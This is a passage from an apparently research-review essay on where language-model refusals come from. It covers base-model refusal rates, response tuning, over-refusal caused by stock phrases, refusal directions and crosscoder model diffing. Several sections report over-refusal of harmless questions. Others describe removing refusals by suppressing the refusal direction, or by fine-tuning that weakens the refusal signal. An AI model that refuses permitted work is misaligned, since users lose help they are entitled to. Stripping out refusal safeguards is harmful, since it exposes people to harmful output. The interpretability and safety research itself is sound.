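The results in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) are harder to reconcile with the post. The paper tested five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench, with WildGuard as the judge. The base checkpoint refused hardly any of them, while each of the four post-training checkpoints refused nearly all. A classifier that favours text resembling GPT-4 conversations had ranked the web pages in OLMo 2's training data, so a corpus of chatbot-like text evidently doesn't guarantee a base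 model that refuses.

The model's small size may have affected the result, although the Qwen model in the post was half as large. The choice of judge may have affected it too. Phrase matching would count a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" and then becomes nonsense as a refusal, but WildGuard might not, because it classifies replies by meaning. Labunets also cautions that the checkpoints differ in data, objectives and training history, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any single stage.

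More recent figures fall between these extremes. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often three base models refused questions from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions. Llama 3 8B refused 48% of them, Qwen 2.5 7B 35% and Mistral 7B 16%.

| Base model | Measured by | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | LessWrong post | About half |
| Pythia 12B, speaker labels only | Follow-up to the post | 13% |
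| Pythia 12B, with assistant description | Follow-up to the post | 100% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Labunets | Hardly any |
| Llama 3 8B | Yu and colleagues | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yu and colleagues | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | Yu and colleagues | 16% |

The rows come from different test sets and judges, so only the last three are directly comparable. Even among those, the highest rate is three times the lowest, so base models have no single refusal rate.

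Other recent papers report how often base models comply, rather than how often they refuse. The ordinary base model in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) produced harmful text for 44% of unsafe prompts. The one in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) did so for 10%, on a different test. The remaining 56% and 90% of replies were not necessarily refusals, because a reply can also wander off the subject or attempt the task and fail. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* gives an example from a chat model whose refusals the researchers had disabled. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the model did not refuse, but it listed baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt and gave no usable instructions.

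A model can even appear perfectly safe because it is unable to answer. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, to an instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5. Their automatic judge classified every response as a refusal but rated 96% of them as low quality. The model could barely write Hausa and often failed to engage with the prompt at all.

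Yu and colleagues have some evidence that inability isn't the main reason base models fail to comply with harmful requests in English. They searched for a small set of components, under 1% of those they considered, that could produce refusals by itself. With those components switched off, their three base models complied with 88–91% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test set, up from 33–48%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen components had a much smaller effect. The models could evidently write replies that counted as compliance. However, the search also favoured components whose removal left a network that wrote harmful answers, so some of the increase may reflect that selection criterion.

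### Training on answers alone

Base models are hard to test this way because they are so bad at replying. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) had people rate how four untuned models responded to ordinary instructions, and the raters found 94–99% of the responses unacceptable. The researchers then taught the models to write replies without teaching them which reply suits which request.

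Response tuning leaves the request out of each instruction-tuning example, so the model trains only on a marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by an answer. During testing, the researchers put a request before the marker as usual. Because the fine-tuning examples contained no requests, the model's ability to give a relevant answer must come from pretraining. After response tuning on 52,000 answers written mostly by GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B gave acceptable replies to 97% of ordinary instructions.

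An and colleagues trained models on 1,000 ordinary answers mixed with 100, 200 or 500 refusals. Each refusal gave a reason, such as that the act was illegal or would hurt someone, but appeared without the harmful request it had originally answered. They trained a second set of models on the same responses with the requests included. They then gave all the models harmful requests from four test sets, and a larger model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

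When trained on the GPT-4 answers with 500 refusals mixed in, Gemma 2 9B refused 88% of harmful requests after response tuning, which trains on answers without the requests, and 92% after ordinary instruction tuning. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on a smaller hand-picked set of answers, refused 85% after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning. It also refused more of the harmless questions in XSTest after response tuning (29%) than after instruction tuning (13%). Mistral 7B refused 39–49% of harmful requests after response tuning, depending on the set of ordinary answers, compared with 69–89% after instruction tuning.

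Bayes' rule helps to show what the models must have known already. For a request *x*, the odds of refusing rather than answering are:

p(refuse | x) / p(answer | x) = [p(refuse) / p(answer)] × [p(x | refuse) / p(x | answer)]

The first ratio on the right is the general tendency to refuse, which is the same for every request. Adding refusals to the response tuning data can raise it. The second ratio compares how well the request fits a refusal with how well it fits an answer. Response tuning data contains no requests, so the model can't learn this comparison from it and must have learned it in pretraining.

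In the Llama example, the added refusals raised the odds of refusing roughly ninefold for the unsafe questions in XSTest and threefold for the harmless ones. A general increase in reluctance should have raised both by about the same factor. The difference is probably due to the reasons given in the refusals, because a model that has read millions of questions and replies can match a refusal that mentions crime to a request about crime.

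This supports one part of the selection hypothesis, that the model can distinguish which requests suit a refusal before safety tuning. Whether it is already inclined to refuse is less clear, because a model that recognises harm and can match a reason to a request might do just as well without that inclination. Repeating the experiment with bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that", would show how much the stated reasons contribute.

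The versions with no added refusals show roughly how often the models refuse on their own, because they can reply properly but were not deliberately trained to refuse. They refused between 18% and 43% of harmful requests on average, and between 2% and 17% of harmless XSTest questions. Some of the ordinary answers used in training may have included refusals, particularly those that GPT-4 wrote. Dolly, a set of answers written by people, probably contains fewer. After response tuning on Dolly alone, Llama 3.1 8B refused 49% of the unsafe XSTest questions and 12% of the harmless ones, while Gemma 2 9B refused them at similar rates, 13% and 11%. The judge also counted a reply as a refusal if it made no attempt to provide the information, so irrelevant replies may have inflated these figures.

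Fine-tuning may not be necessary. An and colleagues also put three ordinary answers and one refusal into the prompt of an untuned model, again without the requests that prompted them. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B handled both ordinary and unsafe requests about as well as when the prompt included those requests. However, the prompt also told the model to avoid harmful content and allowed it to reject some controversial topics, so these instructions may account for part of the result.

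As with the newer models in the LessWrong post, nobody outside the companies knows exactly what was in the pretraining data for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. An and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the first OLMo 7B, whose training data is public and, according to its developers, included no instruction data in pretraining. After response tuning with refusals, it refused 68% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The version tuned on both the refusals and the requests they answered refused 97%, so OLMo still learned something from the requests.

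## How safety tuning fixes the wording of refusals

In response tuning, a model has to work out for itself which requests to refuse, but the training examples supply the wording. Ordinary safety tuning also narrows that wording to a few stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Meta's Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

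Both base models' pretraining data surely included all of these phrases. For each model, safety tuning may have selected a phrase the base model already tended to produce, or imposed one from outside. Which is more likely depends on the training method.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that, given a harmful request, a base model outputs "I'm sorry, but I can't" with probability 0.05 and "I must respectfully decline" with probability 0.0005. Otherwise, it does not refuse. These numbers are invented, and the example treats each phrase as a single choice.

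In supervised fine-tuning, the developers write the phrase into the training examples. The loss on an example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the target text. This is about 3.0 nats for the common phrase and 7.6 for the rare one. Training lowers the loss by making the phrase more probable. To reach a probability of 0.9, the log-odds must rise by 5.1 for the common phrase and by 9.8 for the rare one. By this measure, a phrase that is a hundred times less likely is only about twice as hard to teach. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the examples. With enough training, the base model's preference therefore stops mattering, and an assistant whose examples all use "I must respectfully decline" will use that phrase too.

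Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model itself writes. If a model uses one refusal phrase in 5% of its responses and another in 0.05%, then in 1,000 samples the first will appear about 50 times, while the second has a 61% chance of never appearing. A phrase that never appears gets no reward, however highly the scoring program would have rated it.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible outcome of such training:

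π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(y | x) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability for reply *y* to prompt *x*, *R* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Tuning multiplies the probabilities of two phrases with the same reward by the same factor, so the common one stays a hundred times more likely than the rare one. If a refusal gets a reward of 1, anything else gets 0 and β is 0.2, the common phrase rises from 5% to 88% and the rare one from 0.05% to 0.9%. To become equally likely, the rare phrase would need a reward β ln 100, or about 0.92, higher than the common one's, which is nearly twice as much.

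Direct preference optimization falls between the two methods. Developers can write the preferred answer themselves, so the model doesn't have to produce it first. But the loss depends only on how the answers' probabilities have changed from the starting model, so it starts at the same value for both phrases, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats. If training then made each phrase ten times more likely, the common one would reach 50% and the rare one 0.5%. If developers sample both answers in each pair from the model, rather than writing the preferred one, the rare phrase will seldom appear in the pairs.

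Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning, so when reinforcement learning starts, the model already produces one refusal phrase from the fine-tuning examples more often than others. Further training is likely to reinforce that phrase rather than any wording that was more common in the base model's output.

### What reinforcement learning selects

The formula describes an ideal result, and real training can narrow the wording further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes a model towards only a few outcomes, and that the penalty merely counteracts that push.

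The clearest experiment concerns mathematics. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on maths solutions in several recognisable formats, then rewarded them for correct answers. The models settled on one format, typically within one pass through the training questions. A stronger penalty for departing from the pretrained model preserved some of the other formats.

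Models didn't always settle on the format that was most common at the start. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another, but ended up using the second. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the new model began with similar proportions but settled on the first format, even though its solutions in the second had been more accurate. Usually, though, models settled on the most accurate format. By contrast, a scoring program may give any clear refusal the same reward, in which case each wording's starting probability should matter more.

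*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the general view that reinforcement learning turns a base model's rare successes into reliable behaviour. *Select and Improve* (2026) attributes some of this to training that matches each type of problem with the reasoning pattern that suits it best. But *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that the base model doesn't need to have the complete strategy. In its experiments, pretraining supplied small steps, which reinforcement learning combined into new strategies. Since refusals consist of ordinary words, reinforcement learning could presumably build an unfamiliar refusal in the same way.

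Pretraining seems to matter more for what follows the opening. Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let them continue. The share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2% for Llama 2 and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. A base model can learn from ordinary text that people who have begun to refuse don't usually go on to help. The researchers also compared each chat model's predictions with its base model's, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The two differed most over the first few tokens, which shows that safety tuning had mainly changed how a reply begins.

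### What safety-tuning data contains

Companies keep most of their safety-tuning data private, so the best evidence comes from public datasets. *Cannot or Should Not?* collected 8,650 refusals from such datasets, most of them written by chatbots. More than half (4,894) came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations between people and various chatbots. OpenOrca, whose answers came from OpenAI's models, supplied 1,315, and conversations shared by ChatGPT users supplied 884. Another 1,182 came from Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks. Dolly, which has 15,000 human-written answers, supplied only 27.

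These figures can't show how common refusals are in each dataset, because the researchers didn't collect every refusal. They started with known examples and searched for similar text, which would also favour stock phrases. They did find several clusters of very similar refusals. Many refusals gave no explicit reason, so the labellers struggled to agree on why the chatbot had declined.

Kim and Kim examined Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, the safety-tuning dataset they used in *Refuse without Refusal*. Of its 2,163 responses, 1,922 (89%) opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason. They used a list of phrases to find these openings, so they may have missed unusual ones.

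A finished model's habits may reflect such differences in data. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the two Llama 3.1 models gave no reason in 68% and 77% of their refusals, while most of the newer models usually gave an ethical reason. Li and colleagues suggest that the older models had cruder safety training, but Meta hasn't released the data needed to confirm this.

### How stock phrases cause over-refusal

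Kim and Kim compared the stock refusals they linked to over-refusal with other forms of reply to the same 256 harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered the harmless questions in XSTest after training on each form.

| Form of the safety replies | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% |
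| One of 15 different refusals, then a reason | 55% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% |
| Reason only, original wording | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% |

No version complied with more than 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench or more than 6% of those in a second test set, so the models that answered more harmless questions were only slightly less safe.

"Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage as the stock refusal, even though it has nothing to do with refusing. During training it appeared only in replies to harmful requests, so the model could learn to use it whenever a request superficially resembled a harmful one. Using 15 different refusals weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, the models still answered far more harmless questions than those trained on stock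 refusals alone, so length doesn't explain the results either.

They then tested whether a model would link a stock refusal to a single word. In each of five versions of the data, they added the refusal only to replies to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% for a model trained only on reasons. For "steal", the figure fell from 64% to 52%. The largest drop was for "money", from 60% to 36%, but most of it had little to do with the chosen word, because the other four versions also fell to 42% on the money questions. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so the smallest drop, six points for "kill", is a difference of three answers.

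The same few examples had a similar effect on Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B as on Llama, although the four base models came from different companies and had different pretraining data. Training the other three models on reasons alone, rather than on a stock refusal and a reason, raised the share of harmless questions they answered by 24 to 28 percentage points.

However, Kim and Kim got this effect without any training. They put a few example conversations in the prompt of the untuned Llama model, including two with harmful requests. The model answered 81% of the harmless questions when the replies to the harmful requests gave only reasons, and 52% when those replies opened with a stock refusal. The base model must already have had a tendency to refuse more after seeing a couple of stock refusals. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen a tendency from pretraining, even when it supplies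 the exact wording.

### Training with varied openings

Labunets tested whether more varied openings make refusals harder to remove. He trained versions of the finished OLMo 2 1B assistant to refuse 40 harmless chemistry requests. Each version's refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, in equal proportions. He stopped each run when the model first refused at least 60% of the time, so that all versions started from a similar refusal rate. He then disabled the refusal direction inside each model. Versions trained on more varied openings kept more of their refusals.

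The experiment also shows how easily fine-tuning can make a model refuse questions on new subjects, since nothing in pretraining would lead it to decline ordinary chemistry questions. But it used one small model that could already refuse, and it doesn't show whether varied openings would help against other attacks. Labunets himself doubts they would be a complete defence.

He also compared the openings of refusals in WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, with those the assistant used for the same prompts. The dataset's openings were much more varied. If OLMo's developers trained it on this data, as seems likely, some of that variety later disappeared. Preference optimization or reinforcement learning could have reduced it, but so could greedy decoding.

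### Where the stock phrases came from

Stock phrases may have little to do with pretraining. Annotators may have written some of them and developers may have copied others from earlier chatbots, with the model learning what it was given. Two findings support this explanation. Chatbots wrote most of the refusals in the public datasets, and Llama 2 and Gemma settled on different phrases.

Li and colleagues found similar differences within one model family. Qwen3-8B apologized in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%. Web text is unlikely to explain such a large gap between two models from the same developer, and Li and colleagues suspect differences in training methods. They also found that none of their 16 models hedged a refusal, for example by saying "I don't think I can", although people often do. If assistants had copied their way of refusing directly from the web, we would expect some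 to hedge.

But copying from another chatbot doesn't explain where the wording first came from, because the earlier chatbot also had a base model and annotators. Annotators are ordinary speakers, so the apologies and excuses they write are likely to be ones that a base model has seen thousands of times. Both explanations therefore predict many of the same phrases, and we can't choose between them by looking at a finished assistant's wording.

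Three experiments could test whether safety tuning selects refusal phrases the base model already uses or teaches it phrases from written examples. The first would measure how likely a base model from before ChatGPT is to use each of several dozen refusal openings, then train it by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for refusing harmful requests and no written examples. If tuning selects existing phrases, the model should settle on one it already used fairly often. The second would replace a common phrase such as "I'm sorry" throughout the pretraining data, as Wang and colleagues did with "okay", then train one copy of the resulting model by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning should favour the replacement, while supervised fine-tuning should still produce the phrases in its examples. The third would fine-tune one copy of a base model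 on refusals from annotators and another on refusals from a different chatbot, to see whether each copy keeps its source's phrases through later training.

No one seems to have published any of these experiments for refusals. A simpler check needs no new training, because the Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints of OLMo 2 from before and after each stage of post-training. Counting how often refusals open with each phrase at each checkpoint would show when one phrase becomes dominant and whether it was already the most common in the base model.

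## What changes inside a model when it learns to refuse

Safety tuning might select refusals the base model already learned from pretraining text, or it might build new ones. The finished assistant's wording can't show which, but its activations allow a more direct test. If tuning selects existing refusals, whatever controls refusing in the assistant should also control it in the base model.

### The refusal direction

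A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token, often several thousand numbers long. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a refusal direction, they run a model on harmful and harmless requests, average the activations for each group at the same layer and token, and subtract:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

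*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* computed the direction from a model's average activation on harmless requests to its average activation on harmful ones. It used 128 requests of each kind and measured activations at the template tokens between the request and the reply. This gave one direction for each combination of layer and token, and the researchers kept the one with the most control over refusing. In each of the 13 chat models they tested, one direction was enough to control refusal. When they strengthened it in Gemma 7B, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, which it described as potentially harmful.

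The formula compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests without using its replies, so it gives a direction for any model that represents the two kinds of request differently, even one that never refuses. That direction counts as a refusal direction only if changing the activations along it changes how often the model refuses.

The usual way to compare two of these arrows is by their cosine:

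cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bars stand for length. A cosine of 0 means the arrows are at right angles.

### Evidence for inheritance

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that the chat model's refusal direction also separates harmful from harmless requests in its base model. So the base model represents something about harm, but it might not use this to refuse.

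Researchers tested this by changing activations in the base versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 1.5 and LLaMA 1, where they had already found refusals. When they strengthened the refusal direction in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, both base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. When they suppressed it, both almost stopped refusing. In LLaMA 1, strengthening the base model's own direction often produced incompetent refusals, and suppressing it didn't stop the model from refusing, so its refusals may not depend on a single direction.

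However, a direction taken from a chat model is limited evidence about the base model. It may only make words like "I'm sorry" more likely, and any base model can already write those. The reverse test is harder to pass because a direction from the base model has to control the chat model.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) ran that test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often Meta's chat model refused when the researchers strengthened or suppressed directions from three versions of the model.

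| Source of the direction | Harmless requests refused, direction strengthened | Harmful requests refused, direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| None (no change) | 0% | 98% |
| Meta's chat model itself | 100% | 1% |
| A separate version fine-tuned on Tulu data | 98% | 36% |
| Base model | 8% | 95% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the chat model, although in the base model itself it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. It had more effect in the version fine-tuned on Tulu data, where adding it led to refusals of 85% of harmless requests, but suppressing it there left refusals of harmful requests at 99%. The researchers reached the same conclusion for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the two model families that had provided the strongest evidence for inheritance. Refusal directions seem to transfer well from chat models to base models but poorly from base models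 to chat models.

To check whether post-training had rearranged all of the model's activations, making every direction from the base model unusable, the researchers tested the direction that separates true statements from false ones. A classifier built from the base model's activations sorted statements in the chat model about as accurately as the chat model's own classifier, differing by less than four percentage points on all six test sets. Post-training had changed the refusal direction much more than the truth direction.

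### Evidence for new construction

Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.155 between the refusal directions of Olmo 3 and its base model. The cosine didn't rise toward the end of pretraining, staying between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late checkpoints while the base model's own direction settled into its final form. The directions that carry moral content formed much earlier, and after 1,000 training steps they had a cosine of 0.87 with their form at the end of pretraining.

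A cosine of 0.14 means the two arrows are about 82 degrees apart, so moving the activations along one arrow moves them only 14% as far along the other. This overlap is small, but much larger than expected by chance. In thousands of dimensions, two random arrows are almost always nearly at right angles. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions. Olmo 3 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.016, and a cosine of 0.14 is about nine standard deviations above the average for random arrows.

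That comparison understates the chance of accidental alignment, because real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. When Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same uneven spread, 95% had a cosine below 0.07. The observed value is about twice that, so the base model does have a weak precursor. Noise doesn't explain the low value, since directions computed from separate halves of the requests agreed almost perfectly.

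All 13 checkpoints come from the third stage of pretraining, which follows midtraining and uses long documents. The model had already trained on the Tulu dialogues by then, so the flat line across checkpoints can't show whether those dialogues helped create the precursor. Measuring the precursor in checkpoints from before midtraining would show whether they did.

A low cosine doesn't prove that two directions serve different functions, either. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, impossible tasks and incomplete requests. In Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were close to right angles. Yet strengthening any of the directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests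 in much the same way. The refusals differed most in style. The failed transfer in Llama 3.1 is therefore stronger evidence for construction than any cosine.

Labunets looked for when a working refusal direction appears in OLMo 2 1B. Suppressing the base checkpoint's direction made almost no difference. By the end of supervised fine-tuning a working direction existed, and the directions at later checkpoints were closely aligned with it. But the base checkpoint hardly refused anything, so suppression had almost nothing to remove. Strengthening the direction would have better tested whether the base model had an unused ability to refuse.

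Labunets also offers an explanation of how training builds the direction. Suppose a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal that begins with the token *r*. The gradient of the loss on that first token, measured at the model's last layer, is:

g = W p − w_r

Here w_r is the output vector for *r*, the direction that makes *r* more likely as the next token. W p is the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for them. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes activations much the same way, which produces a single shared direction.

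He tested this on the finished assistant by computing small training updates for different replies to the same requests. Updates from refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while updates from compliant replies or random English words moved them the opposite way. At the layer he used to estimate the refusal direction, the main axis of the refusal updates had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with that direction. This suggests that the direction partly reflects how refusals in the training data begin. But the match is incomplete, and he computed the updates after the model had already learned to refuse.

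The training method also affects the refusal direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training that added written reasoning before the decision to comply or refuse, and a form of preference optimization. In every family, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The direction from the reasoning version was furthest from the others. If tuning had merely amplified an existing direction, the results should have been more alike. However, the preference training used a different set of prompts, so some of its difference may come from the data.

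### Comparing features with crosscoders

A refusal direction is a single average, so it can hide several separate changes. Model diffing is the wider study of how fine-tuning changes a model's internals. One of its main tools is the crosscoder, a small network that learns a shared dictionary of features for two models. Each feature is a pattern in the activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a joke or a request for a summary.

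For any piece of text, the crosscoder gives each feature a strength, which is the same for both models. It also learns two arrows per feature, one for each model, and tries to reconstruct each model's activations by adding up that model's arrows in proportion to the strengths. If a feature's arrow has almost no length in the base model, the base model apparently doesn't use that feature. The standard measure is:

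Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

The score is 0.5 when the two models' arrows are equally long and 1 when only the chat model has one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) called a feature chat-only if it scored at least 0.9, meaning the base model's arrow was at most a fifth as long as the chat model's.

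A standard crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version produced 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only, but about two-thirds of them also existed in the base model. The standard training method penalises long arrows, so it can shrink a weak base-model arrow to zero. It can also represent one shared concept with different features in the two models. A second crosscoder, which limited the number of active features instead of penalising length, produced 134 chat-only features and 62,373 shared ones. Only one of the 134 was wrongly labelled chat-only.

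Several of the 134 features concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes about groups of people, and a third becomes active once the model has already refused. To check that the first two affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues strengthened each while asking the chat model how to make cheese. With the harmful-instructions feature strengthened, the model said it couldn't explain how to make cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype feature strengthened, it warned against harmful stereotypes. Both times it went on to discuss making cheese.

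These results seem to favour construction, since the refusal features are among the few that the base model lacks. But selection predicts that existing features will come to respond to different text, and Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish such features from new ones. They also examined only the middle layer, and much of the difference between the two models was in activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

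*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) set aside part of the crosscoder's dictionary for features that only one model has, which let it compare models with different designs. It found a feature for refusing copyrighted material in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The paper compared GPT-OSS-20B with another finished model rather than its own base model, so the comparison can't show which stage of training produced the feature.

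### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The two bodies of evidence are consistent if pretraining teaches models to recognize harm and post-training connects that recognition to refusing, as the cosines for Olmo 3 suggested.

Recognition of harmful requests is the better-supported half of this account. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests could be told apart from the internals of base Mamba models, which are designed differently from most language models. The models ranged from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. A control based on surface features did little better than chance. Olmo 3's directions for moral content shifted only once after pretraining, during supervised fine-tuning.

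Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without removing the harm signal, and fine-tuning might do the same. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect harmful requests from the original models' activations, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

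At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, they scored the harmful one higher at least 99.8% of the time. This was true even for a version that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last template token before the reply. There, versions that complied more kept less of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. The median was 38% for the versions that refused less, compared with 87% for the others.

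A model can stop refusing without losing the information that a request is harmful. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe can detect information in a model's activations without showing that the model uses it. The experiment also started with assistants that had already been post-trained, so it shows that the link between this information and refusal can weaken while the information remains, but not that post-training created the link.

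*SafeDepth* (2026) found a similar gap within a single reply. A probe could detect harmful intent halfway through the model with fairly high accuracy, but a change in one later layer could still reverse the decision to refuse.

To find out which information the decision to refuse depends on, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of closely matched requests and copied parts of the activations from one request to the other. In Olmo 3, copying more of the moral content transferred more of the model's moral judgement, up to 66% of the full effect. The effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter, close to what copying the harm direction alone achieved. Refusal in Olmo 3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. In Llama 3.1, by contrast, copying the moral content transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the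 effect on judgement, so refusal can evidently depend on different information in different models.

Several of these studies locate the link in the template tokens between the request and the reply. Cao and colleagues saw the readout change there. About 40% of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B respond mainly to template tokens, and giving the base model the chat model's activations at just those tokens made its predictions much more like the chat model's. Base models usually get little training on these tokens. In Olmo 3's midtraining dialogues, blank lines replaced the special markers, so its base model could hardly have learned to refuse at that position. Some of what looks like a new refusal mechanism may therefore be a response to the chat format.

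Some base models refuse about half of all harmful requests, so pretraining must already give them some link between harm and refusing, as well as the ability to recognize harm. The link was strong enough in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 for a single direction to control it, but it was barely detectable in OLMo 2 1B.

### Refusing from ignorance

Early base models often refused by claiming not to know how to help. If these refusals use the same internal mechanisms as safety refusals, pretraining could have created more of the link than the comparisons of harmful requests suggest.

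Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal in chat models using 213 sets of four similar requests. Each set contained an unanswerable request, such as one about somebody who doesn't exist, an unsafe request, such as one seeking private details about a real person, and an answerable version of each. Subtracting the model's activations on the answerable versions from those on their counterparts gave one direction for ignorance and one for safety. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

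Son and colleagues also report that 92–95% of each direction's length lies along the line halfway between the two, but this follows arithmetically from the cosine, so it adds no evidence. The transfer tests are more informative. A classifier trained to spot unsafe requests also identified unanswerable ones with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unanswerable requests identified unsafe ones with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Later layers carried more information about the specific reason for refusing. The researchers conclude that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason is determined afterward.

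*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) seems to contradict this, but it measured whether models recognise impossible questions, which they often answer anyway. It found that the direction for recognising mathematics and coding questions with no valid answer had an average cosine of only 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction. The two directions were similarly unaligned in six pairs of base and chat models. Son and colleagues, by contrast, kept only requests that all their models refused, so both of their directions include the act of refusing. Recognising ignorance and recognising harm could be unrelated even if both can lead to the same refusal.

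Different kinds of refusal share only part of their mechanism. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction in chat models, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Neither they nor Son and colleagues tested base models, so it remains unknown whether safety tuning reuses the mechanism that produces "I don't know how" or creates a separate one.

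## Refusing as a trait of the assistant persona

People on the web refuse in different ways depending on who they are. A base model that predicts their words well must have learned some of these differences. Safety tuning could therefore teach a model what kind of character the assistant is, as well as which requests to turn down.

### The persona selection model

A model that continues a story or a forum thread has to predict what each speaker would say next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term "personas" for the speakers a model learns to imitate, which include real people, fictional characters and earlier AI systems. Post-training picks out and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and the model writes this character's lines whenever it replies to a user. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, credit the idea to several earlier writers,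 starting with Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022.

In the formal version, training examples are evidence about the Assistant. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative. Training on a request *x* with a reply *y* then makes the characters who would give that reply more probable, and the others less. Bayes' rule expresses this for a character *c*:

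p(c | x, y) = p(c) · p(y | x, c) / Σ p(c′) · p(y | x, c′)

Here p(c) is the character's probability before the example (the prior), p(y | x, c) is the chance that this character would give the reply (the likelihood), and the sum runs over all characters.

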